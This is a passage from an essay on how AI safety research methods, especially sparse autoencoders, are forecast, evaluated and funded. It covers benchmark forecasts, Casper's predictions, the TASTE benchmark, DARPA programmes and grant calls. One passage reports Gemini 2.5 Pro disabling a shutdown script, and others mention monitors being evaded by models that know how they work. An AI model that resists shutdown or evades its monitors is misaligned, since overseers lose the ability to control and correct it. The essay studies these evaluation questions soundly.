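An alternative to looking for early signals is to ask people what they expect from a method and check later whether they were right. A manager deciding in 2023 whether to fund SAEs might have wanted to know what score SAEs would reach on some benchmark, what the next big paper would contain, or whether SAEs would beat simpler methods at a job such as detecting harmful requests. Only the last question is about usefulness. People have forecast benchmark scores often enough that their accuracy can be measured, and one researcher published a forecast of a paper's contents that anyone can score. Forecasts of usefulness are rare, and hardly any included a probability.

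### Benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Three measured capability: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and Something Something v2 (recognising what happens in videos). The fourth measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which developers of adversarial defences compete to improve.

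| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

All three capability scores beat the forecast, while robust accuracy fell 3.8 points short of it. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety slowly. The best RobustBench entry from 2020 scores 65.87%, so the record had hardly moved, although forecasters expected it to rise by four or five points. Later networks did pass the forecast 70.4%, so the forecasters had expected that result too early.

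The contrast between capability and safety is weaker than it looks in the table. The robustness result was within the forecasters' 90% range, while the MATH and MMLU results were outside it. Steinhardt (2023) also notes in *AI forecasting two years in* that one model, Minerva, raised the MATH record from 7% to 50%, and its results came out on the day the first forecasts fell due. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the MATH forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and the forecasters would have overestimated progress on two benchmarks and underestimated it on two.

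Steinhardt's review of the second year covered only the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, so it added no evidence about robustness. Among the forecasters it compared, Steinhardt and Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did best, and about equally well. AI experts in a separate tournament came next, followed by "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record, and then the Hypermind forecasters.

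A year earlier, Steinhardt had thought AI experts were even worse than the contestants, but he based this on hallway conversations. The experts did better when they wrote down numbers and had a little money at stake. Selection may explain some of the improvement, since experts who volunteer a forecast are probably more likely to be right.

Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, had commissioned a larger set of questions from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. About 70% of the forecasts were better than one that spread the probability evenly over the possible range. The average score was well below the site's usual level, despite the prize money.

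People therefore tend to underestimate benchmark scores. The robustness result is unusual because it fell short of forecasts. But it is only one number, and it is weak evidence of whether robust image classifiers are useful. A manager given a perfect forecast of 66.6% still would not have known whether anyone needed such a classifier or would accept its lower accuracy on unaltered images.

### Ten predictions about one paper

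On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, the MIT researcher who later argued about the Andreessen Horowitz memo, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. The paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out about two weeks later. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* lists the predictions in full. In short form, with Casper's own verdicts, they were:

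| What the paper would include | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| People looking at what activates a latent and judging whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes |
| Turning hand-picked latents up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Finding and removing a harmful behaviour that appeared in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| Fine-tuning a model through its SAE and beating methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
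| Showing that a model running through its SAE does badly on unfamiliar inputs, which might remove hidden harmful abilities | 20% | No |
| Using the SAE's copying errors to detect anomalies such as jailbreaks | 15% | No |
| Training a model to withstand disturbances to its latents | 10% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that did not appear in the SAE's training data | 5% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits to the model, not chosen by looking at latents first | 5% | No |

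The paper included all three results that Casper thought likely and none of the other seven. Casper also scored the paper, adding 1 − p points for each result it included and subtracting p points for each one it didn't, where p was the probability Casper had assigned to that result. The three included results added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points and the other seven subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of expectations.

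The score is a weak basis for the conclusion. It is the number of results in the paper minus the number Casper expected, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. If the ten results were independent and Casper's probabilities were right, this difference would have a standard deviation of about 1.02, so a shortfall of 0.74 is unremarkable. There was a one-in-three chance that none of the seven less likely results would appear.

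The score also depends on how Casper judged the harmful-behaviour prediction. Anthropic's team had found latents for scam emails and deception. Casper counted this as demonstrating a useful type of task, but not as removing a harmful behaviour, because nobody had shown that SAEs could do that competitively. Counting it as both would have raised the score by one point, to +0.26, and the paper would have exceeded expectations.

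The Brier score rates the forecaster, not the paper. The squared errors for Casper's ten predictions add up to 0.2226, so the Brier score is about 0.022. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. If Casper's probabilities had been exactly right, the expected score would have been about 0.10, so Casper was either lucky or not confident enough.

But a forecast also needs a baseline. Casper had noted that earlier papers already contained results like the first three of the ten, but not the others. Someone who assigned 100% probability to the new paper repeating only the old kinds of experiment would have had a perfect Brier score of 0. This rule is easier to choose in hindsight, but it shows that ten correct predictions about one paper don't require much insight into SAEs.

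### Casper's critique and the replies

Casper praised the paper's experiments, but objected that it relied on illustrative examples and hand-picked demonstrations. To help engineers make AI safer, an interpretability method has to be competitive with other ways of doing the same job, and Casper thought nobody had shown that SAEs were. Casper cited calls for evidence of practical use in papers going back to 2016. Casper also wrote that some of Anthropic's general claims about readable latents went beyond the evidence, and that the company's interpretability papers did not go through peer review, which might have caught this. Casper was beginning to worry that the research served Anthropic's image more than practical safety.

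One commenter asked why steering didn't count as a practical task, since it might avoid some of the failures of training a model on human ratings. Casper replied that the researchers had found interesting latents first and then shown what those latents could do, whereas a fair test would start from a list of edits that somebody wanted. He added that they had not compared SAE edits with fine-tuning or other ways to change a model. He admitted that the comparison would be awkward, because an SAE needs a lot of computation before anyone can make the first edit, while most rival methods don't.

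The second answer was slightly overstated, since Templeton and colleagues had made a small comparison with weak probe directions.

Another commenter defended the decision to work on scale first. They argued that nobody knew before this paper whether SAEs would work on a large model, and that outside researchers could run many of the other experiments but not this one. They said they would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress on evaluating SAEs over the following year.

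That defends the paper well, but not the method. Casper had said only that SAEs had not yet been shown to be competitive, and the comparisons published over the next ten months were mostly unfavourable to them. One of these, AxBench, was close to the test Casper wanted.

### A market on the same ten results

Someone then turned Casper's list into a question on Manifold, where people bet with play money. They could bet on whether researchers anywhere would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten results by 26 May 2025, for a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet or better. Three had already happened, so researchers needed to achieve at least five of the other seven.

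In April 2025, with less than two months left, the same market stood at 16%. It resolved "no" in June. Its creator presumed that the results had not happened and gave others a short time to argue otherwise, so the resolution was based on a lack of objections rather than a search of the literature.

The price was correctly below 50%, but 16% looks high. If Casper's probabilities for the seven results had applied to the whole year and the results were independent, the chance of at least five would have been about 1 in 1,600. The real chance was higher, because every laboratory had a year to produce the results and progress on one task would probably have helped with others. But by April 2025 Google DeepMind had already announced that it was cutting back its SAE research. Fewer than 20 people had traded, and traders who correct the price of a long shot on such a market tie up play money for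 weeks for a small gain.

This is probably the closest thing to a public market forecast of SAEs' usefulness, but it is a single question, and one outcome isn't enough to judge whether the bettors were well calibrated.

### What developers expected of their own methods

Developers often predict how well their methods will work, without giving a probability. Papernot and colleagues argued in 2015 that defensive distillation would not start an arms race, but Carlini and Wagner broke it eight months later. Mądry and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than theirs, and this has held up. The DeepMind team expected SAE probes to do better than dense probes on unfamiliar harmful requests, but the SAE probes did worse.

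Three examples are too few to calculate a success rate, especially since they come from well-known cases. But the forecast that held up was narrower than the one about distillation, and Mądry's team had searched extensively before making it. Their broader claim, that secure neural networks were within reach, still hasn't come true.

Many other statements, such as Chris Olah's May 2024 remark about the roadblock, are too vague to score. Two months later, Anthropic published a note by Olah called "The Next Five Hurdles". Both can be sincere, and a list of remaining problems is more informative than an interview quote, but a funder can't learn from either how likely the problems are to be solved by a given date.

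In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. People can sensibly set goals they will probably miss, so this was not quite a forecast. But investors, officials and other researchers are likely to read it as a sign of what Anthropic thought possible.

As of December 2026, Anthropic has not reached the goal. The deadline, "by 2027", is weeks away if it means the start of that year and a year away if it means the end. Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities and does not yet rely on its monitors as the main safeguard. Even with the best tool in AuditBench, the small AI investigator missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs. A stronger investigator would probably do better, and tools that translate activations into text are improving quickly, so the goal could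 still be met if the deadline is the end of 2027.

Even then, people may disagree about whether Anthropic has succeeded, because nobody has a full list of a real model's problems. Anthropic could have avoided this by setting a test in advance, such as what share of planted faults auditors must find and how many false alarms they may raise.

### Whether a finding will replicate

Other sciences have a longer record of forecasting research results. In a replication market, researchers trade a contract that pays, say, $1 if a new team repeats a published experiment and gets the same result. A price of 70 cents means that traders as a group think the chance of success is about 70%. In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects from the social and behavioural sciences, covering 103 findings. About half of the findings replicated. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction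 of success, the markets were right about 73% of the findings. Survey answers from the same kinds of experts correlated with the results about as strongly as market prices did.

Researchers evidently know something about which findings in their field are shaky, even when the published record doesn't show it, so asking AI researchers about a popular method may help. But an oversold method would often pass a replication test. If another team had rerun Papernot's original attack on a distilled network, the attack would presumably have failed again, because the published numbers were accurate. To see that the defense was oversold, the team would have needed to predict the result of an attack that nobody had designed yet.

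### Which of two ideas will score higher

Forecasting the result of a new experiment is closer to what a funder needs. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used 1,585 pairs of competing methods, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safeguards, with each pair taken from a single conference paper. The methods were compared on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the one that did better on most of them. The forecaster had to predict the winner from descriptions of the methods and the names of the benchmarks, without seeing any results.

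The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 older pairs and let it search papers published before June 2024. At least one method in each test pair was newer than that. The system picked the winner 77% of the time. Without the fine-tuning, the same model scored about 52%. Guessing at random each time would have scored 25%, because the team showed each model every pair in both orders and marked it wrong if its two answers disagreed. Wen and colleagues nonetheless describe the 52% score as no better than guessing.

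Twenty-five experts in language research also judged 45 of the pairs, with five experts on each. The experts' majority vote was right on 48.9% of pairs, and the system was right on 64.4%. Taking only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the team had seen the results, raised the experts' accuracy to 60%. The experts spent an average of only nine minutes on each pair. Because 45 pairs is a small sample, the system's true accuracy on such pairs could be anywhere from about 50% to 77%.

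The experts agreed little about which methods would work, and where they did agree, they were no more accurate than chance. Their answers matched their own group's majority 75% of the time, but each majority includes the expert's own vote, so five people tossing coins would match their majority 69% of the time.

Popularity could also mislead a forecaster, so the team added the names of ten famous laboratories, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to descriptions of the losing methods. The system remained accurate, though it was somewhat biased toward complex and specialised ideas.

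The hardest test used 33 comparisons between unpublished ideas and their baselines. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system was right on 21 of the 33 (63.6%). This is promising but far from conclusive, because random guessing would do at least as well about one time in 12.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports the general finding with a different set of results from public leaderboards. Its fine-tuned models matched or beat leading general-purpose models. The paper covers only language tasks.

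These systems learn from the results that papers and leaderboards report. If a paper compares its method with a badly tuned baseline, that comparison still counts as a win for the method in the training data. A system trained on such data in 2024 might have predicted correctly that each new SAE design would beat the last one on reconstruction, but that would not have helped a manager judge whether SAEs could beat a linear probe. These systems might be much more useful if they were trained only on comparisons with strong baselines on downstream tasks, but few such comparisons exist.

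Other tests use targets that are even further from usefulness. *TastyBench* found that leading models were quite bad at predicting how quickly a paper would collect citations, and suggested that citations were a flawed measure anyway. Psychology papers that fail to replicate can collect more citations than sound ones, so a good score would not have been very reassuring. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 1,099 research proposals from conference submissions and labelled them with reviewers' soundness ratings, but a sound proposal can still lead to a method that nobody needs.

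### Which safety proposal is better

AI models now do very well at research when they can measure their progress. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems and let them design experiments for a separate coding agent to run. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37).

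Models do much worse when they have no score to measure their progress. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. Pairs of researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings.

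Before the discussion, two researchers who had each rated the same two proposals agreed on the better one 53% of the time. After it, they agreed 68% of the time when one of them felt strongly confident. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a strongly confident researcher had rated at least two points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time. Because these pairs were unusually clear, 53% is a better guide to how often experts agree on an ordinary pair.

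The discussions also showed why experts disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. An experiment could settle only the disagreements about facts.

Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, choosing the preferred proposal 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Random guessing on 92 pairs has a standard error of about 5.2 points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would score nearly 60% on average. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and it improved by a similar amount when it had to rate proposals one at a time.

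Fable 5 also reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Judging by its overall score, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Models seem to have favoured the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were told not to focus on this. Hiding the question improved their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

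Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the models' ranking is uncertain.

One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. Laboratories spend much longer before committing a team to a method, so both might do better in practice.

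The larger limitation, which more time would not fix, is that nobody carried out the proposals. The labels record what researchers liked, so a model would lose a point for correctly predicting that a popular proposal would fail. Carrying out a proposal takes months, and even then some of the most important results would be missing. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that it is hard to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. A benchmark like TASTE built in early 2024, when SAEs were most popular, would probably have rewarded a preference for proposals to build bigger SAEs.

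## How laboratories and funders could choose methods better

When two experienced safety researchers compare two proposals, they agree on which is better only slightly more often than chance, yet researchers like them decide which methods to fund. Funders can reduce the risk of backing an oversold method by asking for evidence that it is useful and deciding in advance when they want to see that evidence. Four large programmes have approached these two steps very differently.

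### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned a four-year programme on explainable AI (XAI) as saliency maps were becoming popular. Gunning (2016) described the plan to possible applicants in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Each team would build a system that explained its decisions to a user, such as an analyst searching through video or an operator directing drones. A separate evaluator would then measure whether the explanations improved the user's decisions, whether the user could predict what the system would do, and whether the user trusted it when they should. Users' ratings of the explanations would be only one of several measures. The evaluator would also run existing techniques to provide baselines.

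The timing was less strict. The teams could choose their own test problems for the first 18 months, then would face common problems set by the evaluator for the remaining 30. DARPA expected to pay each team between $800,000 and $2 million a year, so the programme would have cost roughly $9–22 million a year with the 11 teams it eventually chose.

DARPA dropped the common problems. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) explained in their retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, that they had come to think it more valuable to explore many approaches across many kinds of problem. The evaluator instead scored how well each team had designed its own user studies. DARPA could use these scores to judge whether to believe a team's result, but not to tell whose method helped most.

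The programme did get researchers to test explanations on people, about 12,700 in all, which Suh and colleagues found to be very rare. Turek, who had taken over as manager, summarised the results in *Explainable AI (XAI)* in 2021. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make them do worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong.

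A team at Berkeley got one of the clearest benefits without involving users. It used explanation tools to check whether a classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training, and raised the classifier's accuracy on bird species from 82.3% to 85.0%. Other teams ran into more basic problems. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports that many AI agents that seemed to perform well were too brittle to explain.

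### DARPA's programme on adversarial defences

DARPA was stricter with its next programme in this area. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) invited proposals for adversarial defences and fixed the scores before anyone applied. Let N be a system's accuracy when nobody attacks it, and P its accuracy under attack without a defence. Let B be its accuracy under attack with a baseline defence, and M its accuracy with the new one. Then

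share of lost accuracy recovered = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement over the baseline = (M − P) / (B − P)

The call gave Mądry's adversarial training as an example baseline. For images, a new defence had to score above 0.3 and 1.3 in the first phase, 0.7 and 2 in the second, and 0.95 and 3 by the end of the fourth year.

Applying these formulas to CIFAR10 suggests that the final target was too high. Assume that an ordinary network gets 95% of unaltered images right and none under attack. Mądry's network gets 44% right under attack, so even a defence that restored all 95% would score only 95/44 = 2.2 on the second measure, below the target of 3. The best CIFAR10 network on RobustBench, at 73.71%, would score 0.78 and 1.7, which misses one of the second-phase targets. For sound and video the final target was 100, which is possible only if the baseline recovers 1% or less of the lost accuracy.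 GARD used larger datasets on which baselines may have done worse, but funders can set a target in advance and still choose it badly.

GARD also kept developers and testers apart by not letting any organisation win contracts for both. But the call told teams to use published attacks and not to develop new ones. Athalye and colleagues had shown a year earlier that attackers usually have to adapt their attack to the defence. GARD's testers could adapt published attacks to a new setting, such as stickers on a real object, but the call did not ask them to study each defence and design an attack for it.

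The programme's most lasting products are probably its tools. DARPA's *GARD* lists a free toolbox of attacks, a dataset of printed patches that fool object detectors, and a set of typical defences for people to practise on. It also lists Armory, a testbed that, according to DARPA (2021), lets researchers repeat an evaluation across a range of attacks and change the scenario.

In March 2024 Turek said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported the remarks but gave no scores on GARD's own two measures. The Pentagon asked for $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending on schedule.

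### Two calls for safety research in 2025

In its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. It wrote that researchers had found few cases where interpretability beat methods that ignore a model's internals. It asked for new ways to find the concepts inside models, especially alternatives to sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

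Open Philanthropy's detailed guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), set different conditions for different research areas. Applicants who wanted to use a model's internals for a practical task had to compare their method with the strongest alternatives that don't use internals. Those who wanted to monitor activations with probes had to compare the probes with a model fine-tuned on the same labels or, if labels were scarce, with a model that had only been given instructions. Those working on unlearning had to let an attacker with full access to the model try to recover the removed knowledge.

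The guide also warned against "hill-climbing" established metrics through small changes to existing techniques. It suggested that applicants check whether a probe works equally well on a randomised model. These conditions cover most of the weaknesses researchers had found in SAE papers. But good advice can date quickly. The guide recommended the suitable parts of SAEBench for comparing new techniques, and a year later Chanin's audit found that two of SAEBench's metrics were unreliable.

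Open Philanthropy asked applicants to include these comparisons in their plans but did not ask for results before it paid. Grants followed within months. The computer scientist Huan Sun had received two by September 2025, according to a university notice reposted by Granted AI. Individual projects typically last between six months and two years, so it is too early to say whether the conditions led to better research.

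The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, asked applicants for less evidence of usefulness. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical outputs, and a team that can deliver. It does not mention baselines. It asks for work that goes "beyond incremental improvements", which may discourage people from proposing a careful comparison of existing methods.

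The project pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones, and reviews a final report. AISI can therefore stop paying if the work isn't being done. But a team can meet every milestone, such as training and publishing an SAE, without finding out whether the result is useful.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and funded 60. Its timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first decisions. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the awards, a total fund of £27 million, and a planned second round in February 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later told applicants that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

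A baseline would make little sense for some of these projects. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* covers work ranging from theory to experiments, and one of the grants went to economists who study how rules and incentives could help control AI. AISI therefore had to rely heavily on expert judgement.

### How well reviewers predict results

The largest body of evidence on expert judgement comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents, even after controlling for the applicants' past success.

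Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed these data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because a funder with little money chooses among applications like these. Within this group, the scores did a poor job of distinguishing more productive grants from less productive ones.

Both findings can be true. Researchers can easily detect a correlation of 0.1 between scores and results in a sample of 100,000 grants, but with a correlation that low, the better-scored of two grants turns out better only about 53% of the time. Neither analysis could include what rejected applicants would have done with the money, and both relied largely on citations, which are a poor guide to usefulness.

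Machine-learning conferences have tested whether reviewers agree. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS had two separate committees decide on the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on 43 of them (26%), and each rejected more than half of what the other accepted, compared with about three quarters if they had chosen at random. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23%, and each rejected about half of what the other accepted.

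Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had run the first experiment, later found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the papers the conference had accepted, but some correlation among those it had rejected. Reviewers therefore seem more useful for removing weak proposals than for choosing among good ones. A funder could use them to cut 800 applications to 100, then spend some of its money on small trials before choosing which projects to fund.

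### Fixing the task and the baseline in advance

If researchers name the task and the baseline before they start, they can't later switch to whichever comparison makes their method look best. For example, in DeepMind's experiment on harmful requests, the team had written down what it expected SAE probes to do better, so it could recognise that the probes had failed.

The comparison itself takes little time, since a linear probe can be trained in minutes once someone has collected the examples. Choosing the task is harder, as the XAI programme found, because one task rarely suits every method. A funder could let each team choose its own task but have someone else approve the baseline, since the team has the most to gain from a weak one.

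Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a version of this remedy in December 2025, when it published its working rules. The team starts from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then looks for a "proxy task", a measurable task that it can try on today's models. This is closer to a downstream task than to a proxy metric. The researchers ask whether success on the task would make them believe they were closer to the goal, and they keep looking for ways the task could mislead them. For example, a lie detector might do very well on a test by catching only models that write "I should lie now".

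The team's second rule is to try the simplest method first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. In the team's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals.

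### Deciding when to stop

The DeepMind team also limits how long its researchers may explore an idea without a task. They aim to find out within about two weeks whether the idea is promising, then look for a task on which their findings make a difference, and preferably discuss it with someone outside the project. The team advises researchers who still have no task to extend the deadline only once.

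There is little direct evidence that such rules work. The team adopted its own after its retreat from SAEs and has not compared projects that followed them with projects that didn't. The best argument for the rules is how little the team learned from its first months of work on SAEs in 2024.

A stopping rule also has to limit the number of attempts. Suppose a useless method has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. If its developers can run five independent tests and continue the project if the method passes any of them, the chance of continuing rises to 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. They need to decide beforehand how many tests they will run and what result would end the project.

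The main drawback is that people will sometimes stop too early. Influence functions seemed to fail in deep networks until Bae and colleagues worked out what they were predicting. The DeepMind team acknowledges that a two-week limit suits experiments that take hours better than it suits developing a new kind of model. Laboratories and funders could limit the damage by ending funding for growth but keeping a small team on the problem, much as DeepMind left open the possibility of returning to SAEs.

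### Paying people to find faults

Testing by independent attackers has the strongest case of any remedy here. Tramèr and colleagues weakened thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them, but had less reason than an outsider to keep trying.

Good attackers are scarce, and a funder that can't judge an attack may pay for a weak one. Attackers on a fixed fee lose nothing by giving up early, but if the funder pays only for successful attacks, few people will want to work on a defence that looks strong. A fixed fee plus a bonus for success might work. The funder could also check the attackers' skill with planted errors like Zimmermann's, and withhold the fee from anyone who can't find them.

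The same idea applies to methods that nobody needs to attack, such as SAEs. The outsider would build the best simple alternative to the SAE and run the randomised controls. This takes ordinary skills and modest computing, so it should cost much less than training the SAE. A funder could set aside a few per cent of each large grant for this work and publish the result whatever it is. The proposed conference track for refutations would give the people who do it some credit.

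### Small trials and recorded forecasts

A laboratory can try a method on a small model before using it on a large one. This would have caught many problems with SAEs, since probing and steering experiments don't need 34 million latents. But small trials can make a method look better than it is. Two of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested helped only on simple images, and SAE latents from trained and random networks were easier to tell apart in small models than in large ones. A trial should therefore include at least two sizes of model, to show whether the method's advantage grows or shrinks with size.

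Recording forecasts takes little effort. Before an experiment, each person writes down a probability that the method will beat the baseline, and someone later compares the answers with the result. Building a track record takes longer, because a laboratory needs roughly 40 forecasts with known outcomes to distinguish someone who is right 70% of the time from someone who is guessing. It will never get that many from decisions about whole research programmes, but it might get them in a year from individual experiments. The existing forecasts of safety methods are too few and too mixed to rely on now, which is a reason to start recording more.

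### When a cheap test is worth more than a better forecast

Suppose a laboratory is considering a $10 million programme. The result is worth $25 million if the method beats simpler ones, and nothing otherwise. The laboratory thinks the chance of success is 40%. The expected gain, in millions of dollars, is 0.4 × 25 − 10 = 0, so the laboratory has no reason to prefer running the programme to skipping it.

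A good forecaster might help. Suppose the forecaster is equally likely to move the estimate to 50% or 30%. At 50% the laboratory goes ahead and expects to gain $2.5 million, and at 30% it does nothing, so the forecast is worth $1.25 million on average.

Alternatively, the laboratory could run a small trial for $0.3 million. If 80% of good methods and 20% of bad ones pass, and the laboratory goes ahead only after a pass, it will go ahead 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% of the time. It expects to gain 0.32 × 25 − 0.44 × 10 − 0.3 = $3.3 million.

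| Information before the decision | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| None | $0 |
| A free forecast of 50% or 30% | $1.25 million |
| A trial on the real task | $3.3 million |
| A trial that 70% of bad methods also pass | $0.3 million |

The last row shows a trial that uses a poor proxy metric. It costs the same, and good methods pass it just as often, but it is worth less than a tenth as much because it rarely stops a bad programme. Here, improving the test matters more than improving the forecaster.

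The trial isn't always worth running. If the laboratory had started with a 5% chance of success, a pass would have raised this only to about 17%, well below the 40% it needs to break even, so the trial could not have changed its decision and would have wasted $0.3 million. A forecaster who could separate good methods from bad ones as well as the trial does, for free, would also be the better choice, but on current evidence nobody forecasts safety methods that well.

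### When AI agents run the trials

Trials are also getting easier to run. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents try many ways of reducing ten measurable faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

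Models did poorly on *TASTE*, but an agent that can run an experiment doesn't need to judge a proposal well to find out that it fails. If a trial costs a tenth as much, a laboratory can test ten proposals on the same budget instead of debating which one to test.

Running more trials also makes it more likely that the top method scored well by luck, as happens when researchers pick the best of many SAE probes by test score. The laboratory has to retest the winner on data that the agents never saw, against a baseline tuned as much. The faults studied were also ones that researchers already knew how to measure, in models much smaller than those people worry about most. If the score is a poor proxy, agents that improve it may produce oversold methods faster.

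### The case for research with no early use

All these remedies favour methods that quickly become useful. Many scientists object that important discoveries often have no quick use. The critic who cited Newton and Darwin to the DeepMind team feared that asking for practical value in advance steers researchers away from such discoveries.

A strict rule against funding methods that lose to simpler baselines could end work on a method that would later succeed. For years before 2012, simpler methods beat neural networks on many standard tasks, and a manager applying such a rule might have stopped funding them. The field that safety researchers now work on would then have developed later or not at all.

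Another objection is that short-term tasks reward the wrong work. Researchers can test a method only on the models they have, but the greatest danger may come from far more capable ones. A monitor that catches today's models lying might fail on a model that knows how the monitor works. Open Philanthropy similarly said in its call that many current techniques will probably stop working once AI can outsmart the people supervising it. It wanted some fundamental research for this reason, although it set a high bar for entirely new approaches. The critic of DeepMind's rules went further and complained that large parts of the field no longer try to solve the whole problem.

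The same arithmetic can support funding long shots. Suppose a programme costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of producing something worth $250 million. Its expected gain is $2.5 million, so it is worth funding. Now suppose that its value will not be visible for ten years, so good and bad versions each have a 20% chance of passing an early trial. A funder who insists on a pass will reject the programme four times out of five for no good reason, and the expected gain falls to $0.2 million.

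The DeepMind team concedes much of this and wants some people to continue curiosity-driven work. It describes an Anthropic team led by Jack Lindsey as unusually successful at exploratory research. That team follows its curiosity first and uses measurable tasks mainly to check its findings at the end. But the DeepMind team thinks the field already has too much work of this kind, so it would prefer the next person who joins to do something more practical.

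The history of oversold methods supports a narrower reply, that anyone who promises an early use for a method can't object to an early test of that use. Developers of saliency maps, distillation and SAEs, or people who cited them, said the methods would help doctors, secure systems or detect dangerous behaviour, and other researchers could test those claims straight away. The developers did not ask for decades to show results. Neural networks would have passed a fair test of this kind, because banks were using them to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s.

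The same history can't show how many good ideas such tests would have eliminated. People rarely retry methods they abandoned after a failed trial, so these methods rarely appear in lists of those that turned out well.

But the argument for long shots also counts against the way laboratories invested in SAEs. If a funder backs ten unrelated ideas that each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If it backs ten teams that all depend on the same idea, the chance is still about 5%. In 2024 much of interpretability looked more like the second portfolio. Funders who want breakthroughs should limit how much they spend on variations of any one method, especially a popular one.

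Basic research can also be tested in ways that don't depend on its being useful. Researchers who say they have found a concept inside a model can predict what will happen when they change that concept. They can also run a randomised control, as Heap and colleagues did for SAEs without testing them on a practical task.
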